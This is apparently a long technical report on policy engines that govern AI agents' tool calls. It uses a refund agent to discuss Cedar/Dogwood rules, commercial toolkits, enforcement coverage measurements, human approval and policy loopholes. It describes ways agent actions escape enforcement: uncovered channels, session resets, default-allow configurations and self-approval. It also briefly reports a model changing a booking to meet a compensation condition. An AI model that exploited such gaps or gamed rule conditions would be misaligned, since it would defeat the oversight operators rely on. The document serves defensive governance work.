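Here $A$ is the agent with its registered details, $P_i$ is the list of steps it has taken so far, and $s^*$ is the action it proposes. $\Sigma$ is information shared across all the company's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, so that an auditor can rerun a decision and check it.

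The Cedar permit for the refund agent uses only two of the four inputs, $A$ and $s^*$, so the engine can't connect the second $120 refund to the first. Ordinary access control uses even less, only the agent and the type of action.

To reach a decision, the engine combines the results of all policies into one score for the step:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j \bigl(1 - \pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma)\bigr).$$

Suppose the refund agent is about to send an email. It has read an order containing a home address, which the retailer rates 3 out of 10 for sensitivity, so the policy against data leaks returns 0.3. A policy against endless runs returns the share of permitted steps used, which is 0.2 after 10 of 50 steps. A third policy restricts the agent to certain hours and returns 0 because the agent is within them. The step score is $1 - (1 - 0.3)(1 - 0.2)(1 - 0) = 0.44$. The retailer chooses the thresholds at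 which the engine lets a step pass, pauses it or blocks it. If the threshold for asking a person were 0.4, the engine would pause this email.

Multiplying the terms gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, an assumption that Kaptein and colleagues do not state. The true probability would be 0.3 if every email that broke the step limit also leaked data, and 0.5 if the two never happened together. The retailer's threshold of 0.4 falls within that range, so whether a person sees the email can depend on this assumption alone.

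Overlapping rules make the distortion worse. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a score of 0.65, but if all ten describe the same danger, its probability is still 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of policies may block an action that no single policy would block, and that companies do not yet have tools to manage this.

The inputs are also rarely real probabilities. An agent that has used 10 of its 50 steps doesn't therefore have a 20% chance of breaking a rule. In the commercial engine the paper describes, the scores are severity ratings that nobody has checked against actual violation rates. A score of 0.44 can help rank cases for review, but a company shouldn't enter it into a risk budget as a measured probability.

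None of this affects rules that return only 0 or 1, because the score is then 1 if any rule returns 1 and 0 otherwise. Kaptein and colleagues expect most of a company's rules to be of this kind. For these rules, the formula has the same effect as Cedar's forbid.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Several of the rules a retailer would want need more than the current request:

| Rule for the refund agent | What the engine needs besides the request | Where it can live |
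|---|---|---|
| No single refund above $200 | Nothing | Cedar |
| The agent has a registered owner | The agent's registry entry | A check before the task starts |
| A manager has approved this refund | Earlier steps | Dogwood |
| No email after the agent has opened a stranger's order | Earlier steps | Dogwood |
| At most $200 per order within one conversation | Earlier steps | Dogwood |
| At most $200 per order, ever | All past refunds on the order | The refund tool or the order database |
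| At most $5,000 a day across all customers | Refunds in every conversation | A shared ledger |

Dogwood is a policy language that AWS released in August 2026. It extends Cedar with conditions about what the agent did earlier, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. A rule for refunds that need a manager could look like this, adapted from a share-trading example in AWS's *Temporal policies*:

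```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"Shop___approve_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
    input.amountCents: context.input.amountCents,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The rule permits a refund if the approval tool returned "approved" for the same order and amount within the past hour. This works only if the tool sends the request to a manager and returns the manager's answer. If the agent could supply the answer itself, it could approve its own refunds.

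As written, the rule also lets one approval cover any number of identical refunds for an hour. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a pattern for single-use approvals, which permits an action only if it has not been completed since the last approval. The page also shows how to cap a running total. With a cap of $200 per order, the engine would permit the first $120 refund on the coffee machine and refuse the second, because the total would be $240. For the customer with three $150 items, it would permit only the first refund. Another pattern lets an agent send money only to an account it looked up earlier. The retailer could use the same pattern to check that the order date in a refund request matches the date in the database.

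A cap on a running total can fail when several requests arrive at once. AWS records a request event when an agent asks for something and a response event when the tool has finished. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) recounts AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up responses, all three pass, because none has finished when the engine checks the others. Changing one word in the rule, so that it adds up requests instead, makes the engine refuse the third.

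The single-use limit on an approval has to work by counting responses, so two refunds sent at the same moment could probably both go through on one approval. The retailer can guard against this by having the payment system reject any second refund with the same approval number.

A more serious limitation is that in AWS's service a rule's history covers only one session, a series of requests with a shared identifier, and looks back at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the identifier, so AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller, who can start a new session to reset the count. Honest customers can exceed a limit too, because somebody who returns one item on Monday and another on Thursday has two conversations, each with a total that starts at zero. A limit per order therefore has to rely on the order database, which keeps a permanent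 record of past refunds. Adding or changing a history rule also ends the sessions in progress, which resets the totals.

History conditions also make rules harder for reviewers to verify. Cedar is deliberately simple so that software can analyse a set of rules mathematically, for example to prove that a particular rule can never apply. According to InfoQ, a policy set with history conditions can't be analysed this way, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A retailer that needs the rule about approvals therefore loses some ability to verify its other rules.

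Joshi and colleagues want a policy language to express more than permissions and prohibitions. Their prototype, AgenticRei, uses deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, and can attach an obligation to a permitted action. For example, an agent may issue a refund but must then send the customer a confirmation within an hour. The engine sends the agent the obligation as text along with the tool's result, and a separate component raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. The language also has waivers, which release an agent from an obligation, and rules that apply to whole classes, so a ban on reading health records covers a new type of health record without anyone editing the rule.

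AgenticRei also lets a policy author state which of two conflicting rules takes priority. In one of the paper's examples, a company forbids the export of regulated data, but a credential from its compliance office overrides the ban. Joshi and colleagues argue that languages like Cedar can't express this. That seems too strong for the simple case, since a Cedar author can write the exception into the prohibition with an "unless" clause. But whoever owns the Cedar prohibition must edit it for each exception, whereas AgenticRei keeps the priority in a separate rule. The prototype returns decisions in under 10 milliseconds, but it only simulates the credential check and doesn't yet run with production agent systems.

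### Two engines as built

AgentCore Policy, AWS's commercial version of the gateway approach, became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A customer creates a policy engine, stores rules in it and attaches it to a gateway. The gateway then blocks every tool call that no rule permits. Customers can write the rules in Cedar or Dogwood, or write them in plain English and have AWS translate them.

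AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds that rules can use outside signals, such as a score for how likely a text is to contain an attack. The engine logs each decision. In log-only mode, it records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always refuse, so the model is unlikely to call them.

History rules work only if the gateway and all its tools are in the same AWS account and region. A retailer whose payment system is in another account would have to bring the gateway and tools into one account or do without history rules.

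Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced a free, open-source toolkit of seven packages. A week later, mosiddi (2026) counted nine in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft engineering blog. The packages include a policy engine, cryptographic identities for agents, a kill switch and reliability monitoring. The engine accepts rules in Cedar, in the older policy language Rego or in simple configuration files, and makes nearly all decisions in less than a tenth of a millisecond. It runs in the agent's own software or in a container beside it, and connects through hooks that agent frameworks already provide.

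This lets the toolkit check more than a gateway can. Its newer module, the Agent Control Specification, can run checks at eight points: at start-up, on the user's input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, on the final output, and at shutdown. A rule on the output could have caught the message that offered Silva the Mastercard refund. Each check can return allow, warn, deny or escalate, so asking a manager is a standard result. In Cedar, the retailer has to build escalation around an ordinary refusal.

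The engine is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between requests. Any information a rule needs about earlier steps must be in the snapshot that the agent's software sends. The stateless design makes it easy to run many copies of the engine, but a $200 cap on refunds per order works only if developers include the earlier refunds in every snapshot. AgentCore's engine, by contrast, records the history, and developers supply only the session identifier.

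Two features deserve a reviewer's attention, a classifier and a trust score. The classifier is meant to recognise dangerous intentions however the agent phrases them, but unlike a comparison with $200, it can misclassify a request. The trust score runs from 0 to 1,000 and places each agent in one of four rings of privilege. Agents start in the lowest ring with read-only access and gain powers as the score rises. Above 900, an agent can modify policies. A security team that approves the refund agent in one ring would therefore want to fix the highest ring it can reach, because its powers could otherwise grow without a new sign-off.

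The toolkit also has a different default. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the engine allows everything if no policies are loaded, though it refuses requests when a policy check crashes.

### Central rules and local knowledge

One argument for a central engine is consistency. With one copy of the refund limit, a change applies to the chat agent and the telephone agent at the same time. Microsoft reports that its customers had been building their own combinations of prompts, classifiers and custom code, and that the security team had no single place to write or audit rules. A central engine also keeps one log in one format, so an investigator doesn't have to reconcile records from six teams.

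A central engine also lets the security team change a rule without touching the agent's code, and it stops a developer with a deadline from quietly loosening one. Joshi and colleagues cite financial firms in which the product team owned the model, engineers owned the infrastructure and compliance staff owned the policy, so no team could later reconstruct who had authorised an action. A central engine records which rule allowed the action, though it doesn't settle who is responsible.

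AWS and Microsoft both argue for central control, but they also supply the software for it, so its drawbacks deserve some weight. The clearest drawback is that the engine is a single point of failure. If it goes down, the company must either stop every agent or let them all run unchecked. Where the law requires the controls, Kaptein and colleagues accept only stopping the agents. They recommend spare capacity, and time limits after which an unanswered request is refused. For the retailer, an outage means that some refunds arrive an hour late. It would do more harm at a company whose agents do more urgent work.

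A central engine spreads mistakes as quickly as corrections. If someone adds an extra zero to a $200 approval limit in one agent's harness, that agent can pay $2,000 without approval. The same mistake in the central engine affects every agent that uses the rule. An attacker who took over the engine could approve anything.

The security team may also lack the business knowledge needed to write some rules. For example, it may not know that customers return Christmas presents bought in September, returns that a 90-day limit would block. The returns department does know this, but if it has to wait a month for a rule change, it will look for ways to bypass the engine, as teams do with slow launch reviews.

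In Cedar, a forbid always overrides a permit, so the work of writing policies can be divided between teams. The security team writes a few prohibitions that apply to everyone, such as a ban on any refund above $1,000. The returns department writes the permits for smaller refunds, including its own limit of $200. The prohibitions then limit the damage a careless permit can do, provided that the department can't edit them.

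Kaptein and colleagues propose something similar with templates. Central staff write the form of a rule once, such as "this action above this amount needs approval", and local staff fill in the action and the amount. Within Microsoft, the level of control depends on the tool used to build the agent, according to the company's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*. Any employee can build an agent that only retrieves information, under light governance, while software engineers get the tools for agents that take action.

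A retailer with one refund agent and one refund tool might reasonably put the $200 limit in the tool itself, where it would also apply to human staff and any future agent. A central engine becomes worthwhile when the retailer has several agents, or when rules span several tools, like the one about emails after a stranger's order.

### When the decision is to ask a person

The $240 coffee machine should require a manager's approval. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one of the actions a policy can call for. The policy still has to determine when to ask, what to show the manager and what the agent may do if the manager approves.

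People are not reliable at reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with agents and computer files, and problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision (some reports are in both groups). In one of these, the agent asked for permission to run a routine-looking set-up script, and approval authorised whatever code the script contained.

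These are counts of things that went wrong, so they don't show how often careful reviewers prevented harm. They also come mostly from people supervising their own agents on their own computers. A manager paid to check refunds may be more careful, or less careful by the fortieth request of the afternoon. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than greater trust in the agent. So a retailer that raised the limit to $500 because managers had approved every request for a month might be drawing the wrong conclusion.

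*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. A manager who sees "refund $240, order 5512, coffee machine" can't tell, however carefully they read it, that the agent refunded the same machine yesterday. It would help to show the manager earlier refunds on the order, the customer's own words and whether the company could recover the money. These details should come from the order database and the original messages, because a summary by the agent would repeat any mistake the agent had made.

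The same paper cites research in which a system carried out a different action from the one a person had approved. The Dogwood rule guards against this by tying the approval to an order number and an exact amount. If the manager approves $240 and the agent then requests $420, the engine blocks the request.

Writing standing rules in advance reduces the number of questions, but the rules may not suit every case. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier findings that a permission set beforehand may not fit a later situation. The retailer's threshold is one such rule. A manager might receive 20 requests a day with the threshold at $200 and 500 with it at $20, which would be too many to read properly.

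The retailer also has to decide what happens if no manager answers. In mosiddi's sample policy, deleting a record takes two approvals and the request expires after 30 minutes. An expired refund request should count as a refusal, with a message telling the customer that a person will follow up. If refunds were approved after 30 minutes without an answer, every large refund requested at night would go through.

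## How many of the agent's actions do the rules actually check?

The retailer's $200 rule affects only refunds that reach the policy engine. Enforcement coverage is the share of an agent's executed actions that pass through an enforcement point, where each action waits for the engine's decision. If the refund agent carries out 1,000 actions in a day and 900 of them wait for a decision, its coverage is 90%, and the other 100 go ahead without being checked against the rules.

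The aim behind this measure is complete mediation, a classic principle of computer security that requires a check on every access to a protected resource. *Metis* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, refers to this principle but claims only "architectural coverage with explicit residuals", meaning that the design comes with a statement of what it leaves out. A reviewer can ask any vendor for such a statement.

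*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, which is evaluating an action, from enforcement, which is being able to stop it. An engine in log-only mode evaluates every action but can stop none, so it has complete mediation and zero enforcement coverage. An allowed action still counts as covered if the engine could have refused it. The paper favours evaluating even actions that nobody plans to block, because later decisions can draw on them. The retailer's engine may never refuse an order lookup, but it has to evaluate lookups so that it can refuse an email sent after the agent looks up a stranger's order.

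### Figures that measure something else

A vendor may report coverage as the share of risks on a list that its product addresses. When Microsoft launched its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026, it described the toolkit as the first to address all ten OWASP risks for agents. Its *OWASP Agentic Top 10* mapping, last updated in March 2026, marks all ten as "Covered". But another page in the toolkit's documentation, *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, lists eleven risks and marks eight "Full" and three "Partial". Microsoft labels that page an internal self-assessment, not an audit.

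The two pages differ on specifics. For the exploitation of human trust, the mapping cites the toolkit's approval workflows, while the self-assessment rates coverage "Partial" because the toolkit has no built-in approval workflows. The pages may describe different versions or packages, but a buyer can't tell.

The launch announcement credits the toolkit's classifier of dangerous intentions with protecting against goal hijack. The self-assessment rates coverage of this risk as "Full" based on a list of blocked text patterns. But Microsoft acknowledges in its list of known limitations that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection (instructions planted in material the agent reads) that corrupts the agent's reasoning. The toolkit may still refuse the resulting harmful tool call if a rule covers it.

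Even an accurate mapping would show only that a feature exists for each risk. The retailer could install every feature but connect the toolkit only to the refund tool. All emails would then go unchecked, and the mapping would stay the same. Metric coverage, the share of listed risks that have a measure, a threshold and an owner, also counts risks rather than actions.

Another common figure is the share of a company's agents that are listed in a registry. Microsoft includes a working inventory, activity logs and lifecycle management in the minimum requirements for its own internal agents, and a company needs an inventory before it can measure anything agent by agent. But a registry can contain all 40 of a company's known agents while the policy engine checks none of their actions. The count of 40 may also leave out agents that nobody declared. To find them, the company has to compare the registry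 with a separate record, such as the list of accounts that have called its language-model provider.

Another coverage measure is the share of runs that the company logs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that enforcement points are a good source of logs because they can write a signed, timestamped record of each action, the rule check and the outcome, whether or not the engine allowed the action. The paper rates them lower for assigning responsibility because they record which component carried out an action more reliably than they record the chain of people and agents behind it.

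Such a log still leaves out every action that never reached the enforcement point, and it may not show what happened to the others. Microsoft warns that its toolkit's audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the engine allowed it, but doesn't verify that the action succeeded. If the payment provider rejects a $60 refund that the engine allowed, someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that the customer has the money.

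### The guardscope measurement

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured coverage by comparing what controls reported with what the operating system recorded. They found no earlier work that had done this for agents. They started with a list of 15 kinds of action, each a different route from a model's decision to its effect, such as calling a tool on a remote server or handing work to another agent. They drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, which proposed their own candidates and criticised the others, so the list is careful but not provably complete.

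They also defined eight placements for a control, based on existing products and research systems. One has no control. Three use a gateway and differ in how much traffic is routed through it or blocked. The others are the harness's own permission checks, those checks combined with a gateway, a policy engine inside the harness's process, and a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system that programs go through to reach files and the network.

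Toyoda and colleagues first predicted, from the design of each placement, which of the 15 kinds of action it would check. They concluded that the simplest gateway would check one kind with certainty, the harness's own checks five, and a kernel control 13. Some results depend on the set-up, such as whether a second agent inherits the first one's controls. Five kinds would escape every placement outside the kernel, even if gateways and harness checks were combined. For a specific product, guardscope makes the prediction from the source code and attaches the relevant files as evidence for each verdict.

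In the second stage, guardscope runs 15 test actions on a working system. Seven are tool calls and eight are other actions, such as writing a file, starting a program, opening a network connection or reading a credential. The harness replays the same scripted actions every time, without a language model. A separate sensor, Tracee, records events in the kernel. The control's own log is only a claim until it matches Tracee's record, and a reported refusal counts only if Tracee found no trace of the action.

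The results for five of the placements are below. The paper reports the counts for the harness-plus-gateway and kernel placements, and the other three follow from its account of which groups of actions each control checked.

| Placement | Checked | Blocked by a network barrier | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway carrying all tool calls, direct network traffic blocked | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Harness checks | 7 | 0 | 8 |
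| Harness checks plus a gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Operating-system control | 7 | 0 | 8 |

Adding a gateway to the harness checks brought no further actions under control, because it only gave the reviewer a second view of tool calls that the harness was already checking. The eight other actions took effect in every run without any policy decision. The gateway in these tests was the enforcement module of Microsoft's toolkit, but any other product in the same position would have missed the same actions.

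The operating-system control, ActPlane, also checked seven actions, but almost the opposite set. *ActPlane* (2026) describes it as attaching to kernel events such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection. The control allowed six actions and stopped one, an attempt to start a program. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action.

This is well short of what the prediction might suggest. A control in the kernel could in principle observe tool calls, since their data has to pass through the operating system, but ActPlane had no check attached to the channels that carried them. Toyoda and colleagues treat their prediction for the kernel as an upper limit on what a control there can achieve, so the run does not contradict it. But the limit is of little use to a buyer without a measurement of the actual product.

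By these counts, harness checks and ActPlane together would reach 14 of the 15 actions, the seven tool calls plus seven of the other eight. This is an inference, because Toyoda and colleagues did not run the two together. The remaining action was a network action. The network barrier in the table's first row blocked both of the workload's network actions, so adding it might leave no action uncontrolled, though nobody has tested that combination either.

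Fourteen checks would also differ in usefulness, because a kernel control can't apply rules about orders or refund amounts. It can't link an event to a particular tool or conversation, and it also picks up events from unrelated programs on the same machine, so Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining it with harness checks.

Few companies can buy such a combination as one product. Toyoda and colleagues sorted about 50 configurations of existing systems by placement. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level policy control they found to test. They classified most of the systems from documentation and source code without running them.

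### What 7 out of 15 means

The fraction depends on the mix of test actions. If an agent made 990 tool calls in a day and took ten other actions, the same harness checks would cover 99% of its actions. The refund agent has three tools and can't run code, so its traffic would be much closer to that mix than to the test's. The eight other actions still matter to the retailer, because the harness is ordinary software that can write files and open connections, and because somebody may later give the agent a tool that does more.

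The test actions also cover only four of the 15 kinds. Results for the other 11, including work handed to another agent, come from reasoning about the designs, not from tests. For the four tested kinds, the simplest gateway gave identical counts with two different harnesses, and most of the gateway arrangements gave identical counts on two types of processor, which is about what one would expect with scripted actions.

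ActPlane was more fragile. It failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel, so Toyoda and colleagues used a single kernel version for that test. It also ran in a mode that, according to *ActPlane*, ends a program after a forbidden operation but does not prevent the operation. This may be good enough for a program that has only just started, but it would be too late to stop a payment. A coverage figure for such a control should therefore be reported with the kernel version and the mode.

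In guardscope, "checked" means only that an action went through an enforcement point. The engine may have decided wrongly, or correctly applied a bad rule. The three $150 refunds on one order would all count as checked. The single refusal in the ActPlane run shows that it can refuse an action, but not how often it would refuse the actions it should.

Other high figures can mislead in the same way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, reports that even when enforcement intercepts up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, agents complete fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. When the engine blocks a bad refund, the agent still hasn't helped the customer, and its next attempt may be no better.

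### Checked against no rules

Coverage can reach 100% while no rule is in force. Microsoft describes one such case in the toolkit's known limitations, where a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. The engine then allows every action by default, but the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". If this happened at the retailer, every refund would go through the enforcement point and be logged as approved.

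When there are no policy files, the engine allows actions by default. This is deliberate, and Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, requires it. The engine also allows an action by default if there are policy files but none of their rules match.

This default is riskier because, under the specification, the engine treats a condition as false and raises no error when a rule refers to a field that doesn't exist in the request. Suppose the retailer writes a rule to refuse any refund whose "refund_amount" is above 200, but the refund tool calls that field "amount". The rule never matches, so if no other rule matches either, a $2,000 refund goes out. With default deny, a rule permitting refunds that used the same wrong field name would block all of them.

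Microsoft recommends strict mode, the toolkit's version of default deny, for production. It offers commands that list the loaded policies and flag permissive defaults, and was also working on a start-up warning and a dashboard indicator that would show whether rules are in force. The word "governed" on the screen is not evidence for a sign-off until a retailer has confirmed that its version has these features.

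The default also depends on how a company connects the toolkit. The integration for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, refuses any action that matches no rule. The OWASP mapping describes the policy engine as enforcing deny-by-default, which is true of strict mode but not of the default in the draft specification. A reviewer therefore has to check the configuration that will go live.

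Version 5.0 of the toolkit will use its newer module, the one with checks at eight points, as its policy layer. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which documents this layer, calls it "fail-closed", meaning that it blocks an action if a check crashes or its input is missing. The policy's author decides what happens when no rule matches. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* allows actions by default and blocks emails to one outside domain, so an email to any other outside domain would go through. A retailer that copied the sample and changed only the domain name would have the same gap.

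The new layer also only returns decisions. The company's own software, which Microsoft calls the host, has to request a decision at each point and then carry it out. If the developers forget to add that request before the refund tool, the layer receives no information about the refund and can't log it as unchecked.

Claims of complete coverage depend on which actions are counted. Microsoft advertises that the toolkit, when plugged into the company's Agent Framework, evaluates "every tool call, resource access, and inter-agent message" before execution. That may well be true of everything that goes through the framework, but Toyoda and colleagues did not test that setup. The draft specification describes the engine more narrowly, as the single enforcement point for all *governed* actions. If only governed actions are counted, coverage is 100% by definition.

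Microsoft also lists limitations in what a single check covers. The toolkit checks an agent's decision to subscribe to a stream of data, but not the messages that then arrive. It doesn't track the credentials an agent still holds from an earlier task, and it doesn't connect allowed actions that together do harm. The refund agent doesn't subscribe to any streams, but a single call to its order tool might return one order or 500, and a count of actions would treat either call as one action.

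### How to report coverage for sign-off

Coverage is the share of executed actions for which the policy engine gave a binding decision beforehand. The numerator comes from the engine's log, excluding entries made in log-only mode. The denominator, the number of all actions that took effect, needs a different source and should come from records that neither the agent nor the engine writes.

The refund agent makes this fairly easy. The payment provider has a list of refunds, the mail server has a list of sent messages, and the order database can log each query. Because two totals can agree by accident, the retailer compares these lists with the engine's decisions entry by entry, preferably using a shared reference number. Any refund without a matching decision is an unchecked action, and guardscope's rule of treating unmatched events as findings, never as noise, is worth copying. A log of the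 machine's network connections and file changes would catch most actions taken outside the three tools. If the only available count is the engine's own, the report can label it "self-reported and unverified", as guardscope does for runs without its kernel sensor.

Refused actions need their own line because they never take effect, so they don't belong in a share of executed actions. In the ActPlane run, Guardscope counted seven of 15 test actions as checked (47%), but one of the seven was a program that ActPlane stopped. Of the 14 actions that went ahead, six had been checked (43%). The gap grows if an agent keeps repeating a request that the engine refuses. Actions that a network barrier blocks also belong on a separate line, since no policy decided them.

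A plain percentage gives an order lookup the same importance as a refund. To correct for this, the retailer can give each action $i$ a weight $w_i$ for the harm it could do and calculate

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the action waited for a decision and 0 if it did not. Here is an invented example from a trial week in which the engine checked refunds and lookups but not emails:

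| Action | Took effect | Waited for a decision | Coverage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50 |
| Email | 200 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| Order lookup | 700 | 700 | 100% | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | |

The weighted coverage is 5,700 out of 6,700, or 85%. If the engine had checked the emails and lookups but not the refunds, the unweighted coverage would rise to 90%, even though the agent could then refund any amount. The weighted coverage would fall to 25%.

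The weights are a matter of judgement, and a retailer that worries more about leaked addresses than lost money would give lookups and emails far more weight. The person who sets them can also be someone who wants the agent approved. So the signer should see the weights and the separate rows as well as the total. The emails row is the most useful one in this table because it shows that a tool can send customers' data out of the company unchecked, which an average of 85% would hide.

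Weights based on past actions also can't account for actions that didn't happen. If no customer asked for more than $200 during the trial week, the figures don't show how the system handles large refunds. A fixed set of planned actions, like the one in guardscope, fills this gap because the retailer can include rare and expensive cases. The Microsoft specification and the new policy layer make weighting harder in practice. The new layer's logs leave out the tools' inputs by default to protect personal data, so a retailer that wants to weight refunds by amount has to get the amounts from the payment provider.

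Finally, the report needs proof that enforcement is switched on. Toyoda and colleagues note that a control can be running before it is ready to enforce anything, so Guardscope starts measuring only after the control has refused one action that its policy forbids and the refusal has appeared in the log. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an early draft, separates the steps at which an instruction to restrict an agent can fail. One component decides, another sends the instruction, and a third receives it, but the enforcement point may still refuse or fail to apply it, so a test has to check that last step.

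For the refund agent, the test needs only two requests on a dummy order, one for $20 and one for $240 without a manager's approval. Only the first should reach the payment system. If both go through, the engine is off, in log-only mode or running without the $200 rule. If both fail, the engine may be denying everything by default because its policy set is empty, or there may be an outage. A test with only the $240 request would have passed in either case. The tester has to check the payment system as well as the log, because an engine in log-only mode records a refusal but still lets the payment through.

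Each tool needs its own pair of requests, because a refusal at the refund tool doesn't show that the rules also check the email tool. The retailer should also repeat the test after every deployment, because a developer can forget to load the policy files in any release, and the dashboard would still show "governed".

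## What goes wrong when a policy is badly written?

A policy engine applies a rule as written. If the rule is wrong, the engine can check every refund and still allow some that the retailer never meant to pay. A policy gap is a difference between the written policy and what the organisation meant. The retailer already has one, because its code compares each refund with $200 while the managers meant $200 per order.

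Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, define the gap formally. They treat a policy as a function that takes a situation $\sigma$ and a proposed action $a$ and returns either "permit" or "deny". An organisation has two such functions. The specified policy, $\pi_{\text{spec}}$, follows from the written text, and the required policy, $\pi_{\text{req}}$, gives the answers the organisation really wants. The gap is the set of cases where the two differ:

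$$\text{Gap} = \{(\sigma, a) : \pi_{\text{spec}}(\sigma, a) \neq \pi_{\text{req}}(\sigma, a)\}.$$

When a customer returns three $150 items from one order, the second and third refunds belong to this set, because the code permits them but the managers wanted to review them first. The set also includes errors in the other direction, such as a refund that the code blocks but the managers would have approved.

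An enforcement point can stop an agent from breaking the written policy, for example by issuing a $240 refund without approval. But an agent can also follow the policy and still do the wrong thing, which Choi and colleagues call "compliant but wrong". Stricter enforcement doesn't help then, because it only applies the wrong rule more reliably.

### Five kinds of gap

Hongliu Cao, a researcher at the travel technology company Amadeus, audited the policies of τ²-bench, the test with simulated customers that the Silva run came from, for gaps. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) defines a loophole as any point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the policy's text alone, and sorts loopholes into five kinds. The airline examples below come from the audit, and the refund examples are invented.

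| Kind | In the airline policy | In the refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Silence on a scenario | Passengers can't change a basic-economy flight. May they cancel it and book another? | The policy covers returned goods. What if the parcel never arrived? |
| Silence on an edge case | A fare change costs nothing. Does the passenger still have to give a payment method? | An item cost $195 and its postage $10. Is the refund above $200? |
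| Conflicting clauses | None in the final count | Refunds end after 90 days, but faulty goods have a one-year guarantee. A kettle fails in month five. |
| Undefined precondition | Passengers may cancel within 24 hours of booking. When does the clock start? | A manager must approve. Does a shift supervisor count? |
| Unclear combination | Basic-economy passengers may upgrade, and economy passengers may change flights. May someone do both in turn? | An exchange creates a new order, and new orders have 90 days for a refund. Does exchanging on day 89 restart the period? |

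The audit found 17 loopholes. According to its appendix, ten were gaps, where the policies didn't cover an edge case (six) or a whole scenario (four). Another four were undefined preconditions, and three were unclear combinations. The only apparent conflict between clauses turned out to be an error in the benchmark's answer key, so a reviewer who looked only for contradictions would have found none of the 17. But the audit covered only two policies, and longer ones with several authors may well contain more contradictions.

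The rule "refunds above $200 need approval" is unclear when one order leads to several refunds. The programmer who wrote the comparison had to pick an interpretation and probably didn't notice there was a choice. The code is no longer ambiguous, but the policy still is, and the ambiguity is now harder to see.

### How loopholes affected test results

Cao then looked at how agents dealt with these loopholes. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the benchmark's 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. A run succeeds if it matches the one outcome the benchmark lists as correct. Cao had identified all 17 loopholes from the policy text before reading any runs. The runs confirmed five of them, which affected seven airline tasks.

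| Successful airline runs | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven affected tasks | 32.1% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 37% |
| Other 43 tasks | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% | 51% |

The results were also less consistent on the affected tasks. Cao measured the variance across a model's four attempts at each task, which is zero if all four end the same way and 0.25 if they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.110 on affected tasks and 0.068 on the others.

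GPT-5 did best on the unaffected tasks, and its score dropped the most on the affected ones. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were just harder, the strongest model's score should have dropped the least. This is reasonable, but it rests on seven tasks. Some failures also had nothing to do with the policy. In one affected task, none of Kimi's four runs reached the disputed decision, mostly because of repeated tool errors. Cao also confirmed loopholes by examining tasks with failed runs, and that selection alone lowers the affected group's average. The 14-point difference is therefore better evidence that loopholes matter than of the size of their effect.

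One of the disputed clauses concerns delayed flights. If a passenger complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel, the agent may offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The dispute is over passengers who complain but want to keep the booking. The benchmark's answer was to issue the certificate. GPT-5 read the clause strictly and refused in all four runs of one task. In a related task, it once changed the flights to meet the condition and then issued a certificate for the expected amount, $150, but the run failed because of the flight change.

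It isn't clear what the imaginary airline intended. Choi and colleagues agree with the original answer that compensation doesn't depend on changing the booking. The maintainers of τ³-bench, the benchmark's next version, decided that a passenger who changes nothing gets no certificate. They edited the individual tasks but left the policy text unchanged. Their edits made upgrading first and then changing flights correct in one task and wrong in another, depending on whether the simulated customer asks for it. Cao objects that the next task involving either clause will raise the same dispute.

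### Why the loopholes did no harm in retail

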